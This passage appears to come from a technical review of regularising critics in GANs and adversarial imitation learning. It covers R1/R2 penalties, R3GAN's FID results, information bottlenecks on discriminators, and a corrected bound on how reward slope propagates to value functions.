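For the relativistic loss with R1 alone, varying the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 100 did not help. Whenever training diverged, the critic's gradient at the generated samples exploded. Early in training, the real and generated samples are far apart, so flattening a powerful critic at the real samples hardly affects its slope at the generated ones, and the local theorem does not apply. With both R1 and R2, the critic's average squared slopes at the real and generated samples were about equal from early in training.

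Training with R1 alone can be stable. Mescheder and colleagues used it on ImageNet, and Huang and colleagues found that a stripped-down StyleGAN2 trained stably on faces with R1 only. However, R2 is less vulnerable to memorisation than R1, because the learner produces new samples for every batch and the critic cannot learn in advance where it has to be flat.

### How FID measures the images, and what R3GAN scored

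Most of the evidence for R3GAN consists of FID scores. To compute an FID, a program passes many real and many generated images through the Inception classifier and records its internal features, typically 2,048 numbers per image. It then works out the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set and combines them:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + trace(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½).

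With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the means are 0 and 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 3, the FID is 1 + 4 = 5. A generator that repeats one good image scores badly because its features have no spread. But FID depends only on the means and covariances of the features. It also favours generators whose critic uses a classifier trained on ImageNet, as Inception was. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that such critics lower FID without making the images look better to people.

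R3GAN was built from StyleGAN2 in stages. Each version was trained on the same number of face photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, and the networks stayed roughly the same size.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its special features and training tricks | 12.46 |
| With the relativistic loss, R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| With modern residual networks | 9.95 |
| With grouped convolutions and wider inner layers (R3GAN) | 7.05 |

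The new loss lowered the FID by only 0.8, and the changes to the networks lowered it by another 4.6. Huang and colleagues think the loss mainly helped by making those changes possible, since training was now stable enough to do without the tricks. Nobody tested this directly by training the final networks with the old loss.

After longer training with tuned settings, R3GAN had a lower FID than the best diffusion models in the paper's comparison, although it generates an image in one pass through the network. StyleGAN-XL had an even lower FID on four of the datasets, but it uses an ImageNet classifier in its critic.

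| Dataset | R3GAN | Best diffusion model compared (network passes) | StyleGAN-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 256 × 256 | 2.75 | 4.98 (200) | 2.19 |
| Faces, 64 × 64 | 1.95 | 2.39 (79) | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.48 (35) | 1.85 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 1.27 | 2.87 (1,000) | 1.10 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.09 | 2.23 (79) | 1.52 |

R3GAN's images were about as varied as those of diffusion models or slightly less so. Huang and colleagues did not test it on large ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

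### Approximating R1 in very large critics

Diffusion models need many passes through the network to produce one image, and adversarial training is now used to convert them into one-step generators. R1 is difficult to use for this because, like WGAN-GP, it requires differentiating through a backward pass, which much of the software for training very large transformers does not support.

Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, replaced the gradient with a comparison of two scores. Their penalty is

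λ × (average of (f(x) − f(x + noise))² over real samples),

where the noise is Gaussian and small. If the noise has standard deviation s in every coordinate, the score changes by approximately the noise times the input gradient, and the average squared change is about s² × ‖∇f(x)‖². The penalty is therefore close to R1 with a rescaled weight, but needs only one additional score for each real sample.

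The approximate penalty stops matching exact R1 when the critic bends sharply within the range of the noise, which can be an advantage. For example, exact R1 does not penalize the spike of height 5 at a real sample, because the spike's tip is flat. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, the average squared change in the score is about 4.1, so the approximation does penalize it. In effect, the approximate penalty pushes the critic to be level across a small region around each sample, not just at one point.

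Lin and colleagues used a generator and a critic with about 8 billion parameters each, and started both from the same pretrained diffusion model. Without the penalty, the critic's loss soon fell to nearly zero and the generator produced plates of flat colour. With it, they trained a model that generates two seconds of video at 1,280 by 720 pixels in a single step. For still images, human raters preferred the one-step model's visual quality to that of the original model with 25 steps, but they preferred the original's structure and its match to the text. Lin and colleagues found FID less accurate than these ratings. Their runs were short, and they kept the image model from 350 generator updates, before its quality started to degrade. The result therefore shows that the penalty prevents an early collapse, but it doesn't show that training converges.

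*SeedVR2* (2025) also uses this approximation, to restore low-quality video in one step. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) approximates both R1 and R2 and combines them with a relativistic loss. It also needs a small penalty to keep the logits near zero, because a relativistic loss depends only on differences between logits and lets their overall level drift. This drift would be a drawback for a policy, as it is with the Wasserstein loss.

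### Variants from 2026

*AgentGarten* (2026) avoids the approximation for critics that consist of a frozen pretrained network and a small trainable head. Let u be the gradient of the score with respect to the frozen network's output. A backward pass takes u through the frozen network to compute g, the gradient with respect to the input. A forward pass then treats g as a small change to the input and computes v, the resulting change in the frozen network's output. The squared slope ‖g‖² equals u · v. Since the head's weights affect the penalty only through u, the program can compute the penalty's exact gradient without differentiating through a backward pass. This works for both R1 and R2, but not for a critic like that of Lin and colleagues, who found that training all its parameters improved the images.

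Large critics often produce many logits, one for each patch of the image, and R1 is usually applied to their average. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) shows that this can hide most of the slope. If one logit rises at a rate of 10 in some direction and another falls at the same rate, their average is flat and R1 is zero, although the learner's loss uses each logit separately. Li and colleagues instead penalise the sum of the squared slopes of all the logits, which is 200 in this example. To avoid one backward pass per logit, they multiply each logit by a random sign and take the gradient of the sum. The squared slope of that sum is 0 when the two signs agree and 400 when they differ, so it averages 200, matching the full penalty.

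*ROAD* also limits the slope of the critic's trainable part directly. An ordinary transformer head collapsed in training, even with R1 on the averaged logits. A head with spectral normalisation, a bounded form of attention and scaled-down residual branches trained well and reached an FID of 14.54, against 19.02 for a convolutional head. Li and colleagues evidently thought a penalty at the real samples could not replace a limit that holds elsewhere. With all its changes, the system turned the text-to-image model SDXL into a one-step generator with an FID of 11.03, better than that of the original many-step model.

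All these learners follow the critic's gradient. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) applies R1 to a learner that cannot follow it, because its simulated orders pass through a matching engine that blocks gradients. The method makes small random changes to the generator's weights, scores the resulting market data with the critic, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. The critic uses the Wasserstein loss and an R1 penalty on real data with a weight of 10. The paper justifies R1 by its local convergence, but the theorem of Mescheder and colleagues assumes that both networks are trained by gradient descent, so it applies here only as far as the random search approximates a gradient.

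The combination also leaves the critic's slope unbounded away from the data, although the Wasserstein loss normally needs a bound. With real data at 0 and the learner at 1, the critic −Kx² has zero slope at the data, so R1 is zero for every K. The Wasserstein objective equals K and can grow without limit, as it would with no penalty. The learner's reward can therefore become arbitrarily steep unless training ends first or something else limits the slope away from the data.

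## Information bottlenecks on the discriminator

Peng and colleagues limit how much information the critic receives about its input, rather than how steeply its score can change. In their variational discriminator bottleneck, the critic receives only a noisy code computed from the input, and they cap the information in that code. They reason that a critic with too little information cannot separate real samples from imitations perfectly, so it should avoid the flat scores that Arjovsky and Bottou found in perfect critics. They also expect the code, which has to leave something out, to keep the most informative differences between real and imitated samples.

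### A noisy code with a budget

The critic has two parts. The first is an encoder, a network that takes an input x and outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each coordinate of a code z. The critic samples each coordinate from a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation. The second part is a single linear unit that maps z to a logit, w·z + b.

Mutual information measures how much the code reveals about the input:

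I(X; Z) = average over inputs of KL(codes for this input ‖ codes for all inputs together).

The mutual information between inputs and codes is zero if every input produces the same distribution of codes. The distribution of all codes together is hard to compute, so Peng and colleagues replace it with a fixed standard Gaussian r, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The divergence of each input's code distribution from r, averaged over inputs, equals the mutual information plus the divergence of the overall code distribution from r. That second term is never negative, so any upper limit on this average also applies to the mutual information. Alemi and colleagues used the same bound in 2016 to reduce overfitting in ordinary classifiers.

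For one coordinate, the divergence from r is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

A code with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a KL penalty of 0 and carries no information about the input. With the standard deviation still at 1, moving the mean to 1 raises the penalty to 0.5, and moving it to 10 raises it to 50. With the mean at 0, halving the standard deviation raises the penalty to about 0.32. The encoder can therefore make its codes easier to tell apart by separating the means or reducing the noise, but both increase the penalty.

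The critic minimises its classification loss plus β × (average divergence − budget), where β acts as a price on information. After each step on the critic's weights, the algorithm adjusts the price:

β ← max(0, β + α × (average divergence − budget)).

The weight β rises while the critic's average KL divergence is above the limit and falls while it is below. With the step size α of 0.00001 that Peng and colleagues used, exceeding the limit by 1.5 raises β by only 0.000015 per update, so β builds up over many thousands of updates. Each batch contains equal numbers of real and imitated samples, and the average covers both. For humanoid imitation, the code has 128 coordinates and the limit is 0.5.

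Adjusting β during training gave better final results than fixing it, and kept the divergence close to the budget. When the fixed value was too small, the policy did no better than with an ordinary critic. A large fixed value sped up early learning but produced a worse policy in the end.

### Why fixed noise is weaker

Adding noise to the critic's inputs is an older way to make real and imitated samples overlap. It works only if the noise is large compared with the distance between them. If the real data are at 0 and the learner's samples are at 1, noise of spread 0.1 leaves the two almost perfectly separable, while noise of spread 10 hides nearly all the difference. The right amount of noise changes as the learner improves.

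Noise on a hidden layer has a different weakness, because the critic can compensate for it by learning larger weights. Suppose the layer represents real samples as 1 and imitations as −1, with noise of standard deviation 1. If the earlier weights grow tenfold, these values become 10 and −10, and the noise no longer matters. Under the bottleneck, the same change raises the divergence from 0.5 to 50, and β increases until training reverses the change.

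Peng and colleagues tracked the critic's accuracy as a policy learned to imitate a recorded dance. An ordinary critic soon distinguished the policy from the recording almost perfectly, even with noise added to its inputs. A critic with a noisy code but no limit on the code's information took longer to reach that accuracy. When the information was limited, accuracy settled at about 80 per cent.

### What the budget buys

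Fano's inequality turns the budget into a limit on accuracy. If half the samples are real and half are imitations, the correct label carries 1 bit of uncertainty. The label affects the code only through the input, so a code with I bits about the input has at most I bits about the label, and at least 1 − I bits of uncertainty remain. A critic that guesses wrongly with probability e can leave at most

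h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits of uncertainty, so h(e) must be at least 1 − I. With I = 0.5, the error rate is at least 11 per cent and the accuracy at most 89 per cent.

This assumes that the budget is in bits, as do Peng and colleagues when they explain that perfect classification takes 1 bit, so any budget below 1 prevents it. But the divergence formula in their proof uses natural logarithms, which measure information in nats. With that formula, a budget of 0.5 allows 0.5 nats, or about 0.72 bits, and the limit on accuracy rises to about 95 per cent. Perfect classification takes only 0.69 nats, so a budget of 0.8 would not prevent it. All the budgets in their experiments are between 0.05 and 0.5, which is low enough to prevent perfect classification in either unit.

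The observed 80 per cent is well below both limits, partly because Gaussian codes use the budget inefficiently. Suppose the codes have mean 1 for real samples and −1 for imitations, with a spread of 1. Each code uses 0.5 nats of the budget, but only about 0.34 nats of that is information. The rest comes from the mismatch between the two clusters and the single bell curve of r. A critic that sees these codes is right 84 per cent of the time. With a smaller spread and closer means, the same budget allows about 90 per cent.

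### Accuracy and slope at the mean

The limit on accuracy applies to the noisy code, but the learner's reward does not use the noise. Peng and colleagues found it sufficient to compute the reward from the code's mean, as −log(1 − D(μ(x))). In the example with means of 1 and −1, the best logit for a code z is 2z, so the logit at the mean is 2 for every real sample and −2 for every imitation. The critic misclassifies 16 per cent of noisy codes, yet the reward computed from the mean separates the two groups perfectly.

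The budget does not limit the slope either. Suppose again that the real data are at 0 and the learner is at 1. One encoder has the mean 1 − 2x, which falls steadily from 1 to −1. Another has the mean 1 up to x = 0.49 and −1 from x = 0.51, and drops steeply in between. Both give the samples the same codes, so they have the same classification loss and divergence, and the training objective does not favor either one. With the logit 2z, the first gives a slope of size 4 everywhere between the data and the learner. The second has a divergence that never exceeds 0.5 at any input, but it gives a slope of size 200 in the drop and zero at the learner, so a generator trained on it would receive no gradient.

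In the method's main theorem, Peng and colleagues prove that the best critic's gradient pulls a generated sample's code towards the codes of real samples and pushes it away from those of other generated samples. The information budget keeps the weights on these terms above a positive minimum. This does not guarantee a nonzero gradient, because each term also depends on how the code changes with the sample. If the encoder is flat at that sample, every term is zero. With a budget of zero, every input gets the same code and there is no gradient, even though the weights stay positive.

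The theorem also assumes that every input stays within the budget, whereas training enforces the budget only on average. If every input had to stay within a budget of 0.5, the length of the code's mean could never exceed 1. The reward from a given linear unit would then be bounded everywhere, which would help against spurious peaks. A Lipschitz constraint does not provide this, because its bound loosens with distance from the data. Under the average budget, however, one sample in 100 can have a divergence of 50 if the others have none. Its mean can then have length 10, and its logit can reach 20 in the example above. An input that appears in no batch can have any code, so a peak can still form in regions that neither the data nor the learner has visited. Peng and colleagues suggest adjusting β by the largest violation instead of the average, but they found the average easier to optimise.

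These gaps help to explain why they found a gradient penalty complementary. They describe the bottleneck as a remedy for vanishing gradients and the penalty as one for exploding gradients. In the example, R1 alone would wrongly penalise the steady encoder and not the one with the drop, which is flat at the data. Real datasets spread over a region, though, so some samples are likely to fall on a steep part. They applied the penalty only to real samples because adding it on the learner's samples made results worse.

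Modest accuracy is also not enough to make a reward useful. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table game in which a peg strikes a ball, trained an ordinary critic with several stabilising measures. Its accuracy stayed at 55 to 60 per cent and its loss near 0.68, barely below the 0.69 of random guessing. Training was stable, but the policy played badly. The critic's logit fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball, so it had learned to associate expert play with staying close to the ball, which is only a small part of good play. The critic also received only single moments as input, and an information bottleneck would not have supplied the missing information about movement over time.

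### Humanoid imitation

In their main experiments, Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom to copy recorded human movements, using one recording per skill. The policy learned on-policy from the critic's reward. The table gives the average joint rotation error in radians over three runs per method. All the critics have the same basic network, and the gradient penalty is R1.

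| Reward | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial imitation | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| Noise on the critic's inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Noise on its last hidden layer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.14 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Bottleneck and gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
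| Hand-written tracking reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck alone beat the gradient penalty alone on every skill except running, where all the methods did well. Combining the two helped most on the dance. On the backflip, the bottleneck alone had the lowest error of the adversarial methods, 0.10 below the combination. That gap may be chance, because the spread between runs was 0.13 for the bottleneck and 0.17 for the combination.

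The errors depend heavily on falls. When the character's torso touches the ground, the episode ends and each remaining moment of its 20 seconds counts as an error of π radians. A character that copied the dance perfectly for 19 seconds and then fell would score about 0.16, close to the best result in the table. An error of 1.31 could come from a fall with about 40 per cent of the episode left. The bottleneck may therefore have helped more by keeping the character upright than by making each pose more accurate.

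The critic's design also mattered. Its weights changed with the character's progress through the movement, so it could score the start of a flip differently from the landing. A reimplementation of an earlier adversarial method with an ordinary network had an error of 2.61 on the dance, twice that of the plain critic in the table. Versions of the bottlenecked critic without progress information did worst on difficult skills.

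The hand-written reward was still better on three of the five skills, and the combination beat it on the dance and on running. The gap remains wide for plain adversarial imitation. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) compared a tracking reward with an ordinary critic on 12 movements of a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid. The median error in joint positions was about 1.8 times as high with the critic. The comparison did not include a bottleneck, so it does not show whether one would narrow the gap.

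Peng and colleagues also replaced the recorded poses with video. A two-dimensional character had to learn to run from 64 by 64 pixel frames, which the critic compared with images of the character. It learned to run with the bottlenecked critic, but not with a plain critic or a reward based on pixel differences. The bottlenecked critic's input gradients were larger and concentrated around the character's body, while the plain critic's had less structure. This suggests that the bottleneck led the critic to more relevant features. However, the policy is not trained on these gradients, so their size does not explain why it learned. The videos were renderings of a simulated character, without the clutter of real footage.

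### Reusing the reward in a mirrored maze

A frozen critic shows more clearly whether its reward surface makes sense. Peng and colleagues tested this with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward that can train new policies. Its critic has the form

D = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability of its action, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor for future rewards. Under certain conditions, the best g equals the expert's true reward up to a constant. With the bottleneck, g and h take noisy encodings of the state as input instead of the state itself.

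The experimenters recovered a reward from the paths an expert took from the bottom of a maze to a target at the top. They then flipped the maze left to right and trained a new policy on the recovered reward alone. The C-maze has one internal wall and the S-maze has two. The table shows the average true return in the flipped maze over five runs, with the spread between runs.

| Method | C-maze | S-maze |
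|---|---|---|
| No constraint | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| Gradient penalty | −9.14 ± 0.4 | −0.14 ± 0.3 |
| Noisy code without a budget | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| Bottleneck | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| Bottleneck and gradient penalty | −9.18 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| Expert | −5.1 | 153.2 |

In the C-maze, the gradient penalty was enough on its own, and adding the bottleneck made no difference. Without either, the recovered reward sometimes overfitted the original maze. In the S-maze, the penalty alone failed completely, the bottleneck alone worked in most runs, and using both matched the expert. Plots of the S-maze reward learned with both show a smooth surface that rises gradually towards the target.

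The S-maze result is strong evidence for the combination but weaker evidence for the budget. A noisy code without a budget already reached 62.3, and adding the budget gained 11.7, far less than the variation between runs. The budget clearly helped only in the C-maze, where the noisy code without it did worse than no constraint. Peng and colleagues conclude that noise alone does not explain all of the improvement. Their table has no run with a gradient penalty and a noisy code but no budget, so it does not show whether the 156.5 depended on the budget.

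The two mazes also needed different settings. The C-maze used a budget of 0.5 and a penalty weight of 0.1, while the S-maze used 0.05 and 0.01. A budget of 0.05 nats would limit an ordinary critic's accuracy to about 66 per cent. That limit does not directly apply here, because this critic also receives the action's probability under the policy.

### Image generation

On CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues put the bottleneck just before the last layer of a residual critic and set the budget to 0.1. They gave these FIDs after 750,000 updates:

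| Method | FID |
|---|---|
| Original GAN | 63.6 |
| Fixed noise on the critic's last hidden layer | 30.7 |
| Spectral normalisation | 23.9 |
| R1 | 22.6 |
| WGAN-GP | 19.9 |
| Bottleneck and R1 | 18.1 |

The original GAN and the GAN with fixed noise tended to diverge late in training, while the bottleneck alone stayed stable. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the bottleneck, because it was the only method with a setting tuned for the test. The other settings came from the R1 experiments of Mescheder and colleagues and may not suit spectral normalisation or WGAN-GP.

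Combining the bottleneck with spectral normalisation often made training diverge. Peng and colleagues do not explain why. Miyato and colleagues had successfully combined spectral normalisation with a gradient penalty, but a method that controls the discriminator's slope does not necessarily work well with a limit on information.

On photographs of faces at 128 by 128 pixels, combining the bottleneck with R1 gave an FID of 7.25, compared with 7.76 for R1 alone and 7.64 for a GAN with no constraint. A constraint could improve little here because the network was already well tuned for this dataset, and even the unconstrained GAN trained without trouble.

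### Whether the bottleneck amounts to label smoothing

Label smoothing trains a classifier on softened targets, such as 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* leaves the information bottleneck out of its experiments, partly because the bottleneck "boils down to smoothing the labels anyway". It cites *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) for this claim.

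The cited work shows that label smoothing compresses the information in a classifier's output, but not that every way of compressing a critic's information is label smoothing. It used 600 examples from two classes to estimate how much information a classifier's logits contain about which training example produced them. This information rose quickly early in training and then declined, and it fell further with label smoothing.

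The best analysis of the relation is by Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, who compares the two losses term by term. For one input x with correct label y, they are

label smoothing: −(1 − α) log p(y|x) + α × KL(r ‖ p(·|x))

bottleneck: −(average over codes z of log q(y|z)) + β × KL(p(z|x) ‖ r).

To match label smoothing with the information bottleneck, Kudo treats the predicted class as the code, so that r becomes uniform over classes. The two methods still take the divergence in opposite directions, and the bottleneck averages the logarithm of a probability while label smoothing takes the logarithm of an average. Kudo nevertheless proves that label smoothing finds an optimal bottleneck on the model's output if the model is flexible enough and no input appears with two different labels.

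Critics often meet the condition on labels, since real and imitated samples in a finite dataset rarely coincide exactly. The best possible code then contains only information about the label. A deep encoder can compute the label first, by memorising the expert's data if necessary, and then send it through the bottleneck with some noise. The critic in the earlier example, with means of 1 and −1, behaves this way and gives real samples a probability of 0.88 and imitations 0.12. Label smoothing with those two targets would produce the same scores. Both methods keep the logits moderate, but neither controls how abruptly the score changes between samples.

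But the bottleneck is only partly equivalent to label smoothing. If the learner imitates well, similar or identical inputs appear under both labels. Kudo tested photographs that people had labelled inconsistently, and found bottleneck solutions that were better than label smoothing's. He suspects that uniform smoothing ignores the similarity between classes, which may matter less for a critic with only two classes. The critic's bottleneck also compresses a chosen inner layer, which label smoothing cannot do. Kudo cites earlier work in which label smoothing made classifiers more vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in their inputs, while the bottleneck made them less vulnerable. This sensitivity is closely related to the slope that matters for a reward.

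*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* used another variant of label smoothing. It replaced only the expert's labels, with random numbers between 0.7 and 1.2, so Kudo's proof does not cover it. This variant performed much worse than a gradient penalty, but that is little evidence of how a bottleneck would have performed with an off-policy learner. Peng and colleagues' humanoid and maze experiments were all on-policy.

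### Uses since 2025

*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds two exploration rewards to the reward from the bottlenecked critic. One rewards the policy for visiting unfamiliar states, and the other for departing from the demonstrations in ways that a model trained on them predicts poorly. The full method beat earlier imitation methods on Atari games and simulated robots, and sometimes beat the expert. The result does not isolate what the bottleneck contributes, because the exploration rewards lead the policy away from the expert's data, where the budget constrains the critic least. Zhao and colleagues also warn that adversarial imitation scales poorly to high-dimensional environments, with or without the bottleneck.

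Other recent robotics work puts the bottleneck in the policy. *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026) uses a bottleneck to compress a humanoid's movements into a compact space of skills, and *Information Filtering via Variational Regularization for Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses one to filter redundant information out of a policy's internal features. Both use the same divergence from a fixed distribution, but in the policy it shapes the actions and leaves the reward unchanged. Researchers have also applied bottlenecks to reward models for language models.

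The problem the bottleneck was meant to solve still occurs in critics for motion imitation. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) repeated Arjovsky and Bottou's test on one such critic, pausing the policy while the critic kept training. The rewards were still uneven across inputs and varied widely.

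## How a peak in the learned reward reaches the value function and the policy

Peng and colleagues trained their humanoids on-policy, which takes a lot of simulated experience. Off-policy learners, which reuse stored experience, can need up to a hundred times less, but they pass the critic's reward through a value function before it reaches the policy. In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis trace how a peak in the reward affects the value function and then the policy.

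### From the expert's data to the policy

Their learner, called Sample-efficient Adversarial Mimic (SAM), stores its transitions without rewards. Each time it draws a transition for training, it computes the reward again with the latest critic. In its simplest form, the value network Q then learns to match the target

r(s, a) + g × Q(s′, μ(s′)),

where s′ is the next state, μ(s′) is the policy's action there, and g, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. Because the target contains the network's own estimate of later rewards, researchers call this bootstrapping.

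The critic has few expert examples to learn from. Blondé and colleagues used at most ten demonstrations and kept about 50 transitions from each, so the critic saw some 500 expert points in a space of up to 393 dimensions. A flexible network can easily memorise them. Suppose it gives one expert state-action pair a reward of 6 and the neighbouring pairs a reward of 1. The peak then spreads in three steps:

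1. The target for that pair is about 5 higher than the targets around it, so Q forms a peak there too.
2. The policy moves its action in whichever direction Q rises, and climbs the peak.
3. The targets for earlier states use Q at the policy's chosen action, so the peak now raises their values as well.

Blondé and colleagues call this an overfitting cascade. Because the policy is deterministic, it can settle on a narrow peak, which a policy with spread-out actions cannot do. The peaks also disrupt the training of Q, because an outlying value can appear in the prediction, the target or both.

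Ho and Ermon's on-policy method estimates values by adding up the rewards that the policy collected over whole rollouts. Blondé and colleagues argue that a long rollout dilutes any single peak. With g = 0.99 and a typical reward of 1, the rewards in a long rollout add up to about 100, and the peak adds only 5 to that, or 5 per cent. But dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the bootstrapped target is also about 100 and the peak adds the same 5 to it.

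The more important difference is probably in how the two methods account for later rewards. Because exploration is random, some rollouts hit a later peak and others miss it, so averaging over rollouts blurs the peak. A bootstrapped target instead uses Q's estimate at the action the policy selects, and the policy selects that action because Q is high there, perhaps mistakenly. SAM combines the two approaches by summing the actual rewards over several steps and then adding Q's estimate.

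The reward also keeps changing while Q is learning from it. Blondé and colleagues tried to stabilise learning by normalising returns and, separately, by using Pop-Art, a method for handling rewards of very different scales. Neither helped, and both made performance significantly worse on two simulated legged robots, Hopper and Walker2d. They suspect that the running averages retained information from outdated critics. In any case, rescaling would leave a peak just as high relative to its surroundings.

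### A bound that fails and one that holds

If a smooth reward guaranteed a smooth value function, a limit on the critic's slope would stop the cascade at its first step. Blondé and colleagues try to prove this for an environment and a policy that are both deterministic and differentiable. They assume that the reward's slope never exceeds d. A is the largest size of the derivative of the next state with respect to the current state and action, and B is the largest size of the derivative of the policy's action with respect to the state. Their result for an endless episode is

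slope of Q ≤ d / √(1 − g²C), where C = A² max(1, B²),

as long as g²C is below 1.

This bound is wrong. Suppose the state is a single number s that never changes, the policy always takes the same action, and the reward is d × s. Then A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. With g = 0.99, the bound limits the slope of Q to at most 7.1d. But Q = d × s × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 100d × s, so its slope is 100d.

The proof expresses the slope of Q as a sum of vectors, one for each future reward. It then uses the triangle inequality to bound the squared length of this sum by the sum of the squared lengths, but that inequality applies to lengths, not to their squares. Two identical vectors of length 1 add up to a vector with squared length 4, while their squared lengths add up to only 2. The bound would hold if the vectors were perpendicular, but a change in the present state can push every later reward in the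 same direction, as it does in the example.

The same mistake appears in an earlier lemma in the proof, which combines a state's direct effect on the next reward with its effect through the policy's action, so correcting only the final sum would not repair the result. The 2022 version of *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, in the journal *Machine Learning*, repeats both steps and states the same bound.

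A safe bound follows from tracking how far a small change can spread:

1. A change of size ε in the current state and action changes the next state by at most Aε.
2. The policy's next action then changes by at most ABε. Together, the next state and action change by at most ε × √(A² + A²B²), which is ε√C′ with C′ = A²(1 + B²).
3. After k steps the change is at most ε(√C′)ᵏ, so the reward at that step changes by at most d times as much.
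4. Q multiplies that reward by gᵏ. Adding up all the steps gives

slope of Q ≤ d × (1 + g√C′ + (g√C′)² + …) = d / (1 − g√C′).

The sum is finite only if g√C′ is below 1. In the example C′ = 1, and the bound gives exactly 100d.

Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, had already proved a correct bound of this kind. In the same symbols, it is

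d / (1 − gA(1 + B)),

valid when gA(1 + B) is below 1. They add distances in state and action instead of combining them by Pythagoras' theorem, which is why 1 + B appears in place of √(1 + B²), and why the constants in the two bounds are not quite the same quantities. Their result also covers random environments. There, A limits how far the distribution of next states can move, measured by the same Wasserstein-1 distance that the first Wasserstein GAN used. For the unchanging state, their bound also gives 100d.

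The main idea of Blondé and colleagues still holds after the correction. Where the condition is met, a flatter reward guarantees a flatter value function, but the guarantee is much weaker than they state.

It also applies less often, partly because its condition measures derivatives with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Hopper's state consists of 11 numbers. If none of them ever changed, the derivative would be the 11 by 11 identity matrix, whose Frobenius norm is √11, or about 3.3. The condition would fail even though nothing in the environment amplifies a change. The largest singular value is a better choice because it is 1 for this matrix and the safe derivation works equally well with it.

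### When small changes grow

A penalty on the critic can lower d, but it has no direct effect on A or B. If g√C′ is 0.95, the value function can never be more than 20 times as steep as the reward. If it is 1.04, the bound after n steps is

d × (1.04ⁿ − 1) / 0.04,

which is about 1,240 times the reward's slope after 100 steps. The robot simulations in these experiments run for up to 1,000 steps, by which point the multiple exceeds 10¹⁸. Halving the reward's slope would halve these numbers and make no practical difference. Blondé and colleagues call the effect compounding variations and compare it to the way a policy's small errors compound when it copies an expert by supervised learning.

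A very large upper bound does not prove that the value function is steep. Rachelson and Lagoudakis point out that when their condition fails, the guarantee is lost but the function may still be smooth. However, *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (2021) shows that the value function is not Lipschitz in many typical environments, and proposes a looser definition of smoothness that fits more of them. A walking robot, for example, can recover from one stumble and fall after an almost identical one, with very different rewards afterwards.

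*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) gives an example in which the cost of each step is simple and smooth but the total cost is not. In state s, the policy takes the action a = θs, where θ is its only weight, and the cost of the step is s² + 0.1a². As the discount factor approached 1, the total cost became more jagged, fluctuating sharply within a very small interval of θ.

The theory in that paper relates the roughness to the discount factor and the rate at which nearby trajectories separate. Suppose the distance between them grows by a factor of 1.05 per step and g is 0.99, so their product is again about 1.04. The theory then guarantees only that the change in the total shrinks as the change in the weights raised to the power 0.21. Making a step in the weights a million times smaller might reduce its effect on the total only about 17 times. No constraint on the critic can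 make such a problem easy for a gradient-based learner.

SAM already smooths the value network directly through target policy smoothing, which adds a little random noise to the action in each target so that similar actions get similar values. Blondé and colleagues show that for small noise of variance σ² this approximately adds σ² × ‖∇ₐQ‖² to the value network's loss, where ∇ₐQ is the slope of Q with respect to the action. This is effectively a zero-centred gradient penalty on Q that ignores the slope with respect to the state. SAM used target policy smoothing in all the main experiments and still learned almost nothing without a gradient penalty on the critic. Blondé and colleagues conclude that a smooth value function is not enough and that the reward must be smooth too. Because the noise is added only to actions, the experiment does not rule out that a stronger penalty on Q, covering states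 as well, would do better.

### Where to apply the penalty

Blondé and colleagues compared three choices of where to limit the slope of the critic's probability D:

- WGAN-GP's choice, on straight lines between expert samples and samples from the learner's stored experience;
- DRAGAN's choice, around expert samples, at points displaced by Gaussian noise;
- the reverse, which they name NAGARD, around the learner's samples with the same noise.

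All three penalties push the slope towards 1 with a weight of 10. Each greatly improved performance in almost every environment. The penalty along the lines generally gave the highest returns, except on the easiest task, balancing a double pendulum. Its returns were also steadier late in training, when those from the other two became erratic on the simulated robots Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

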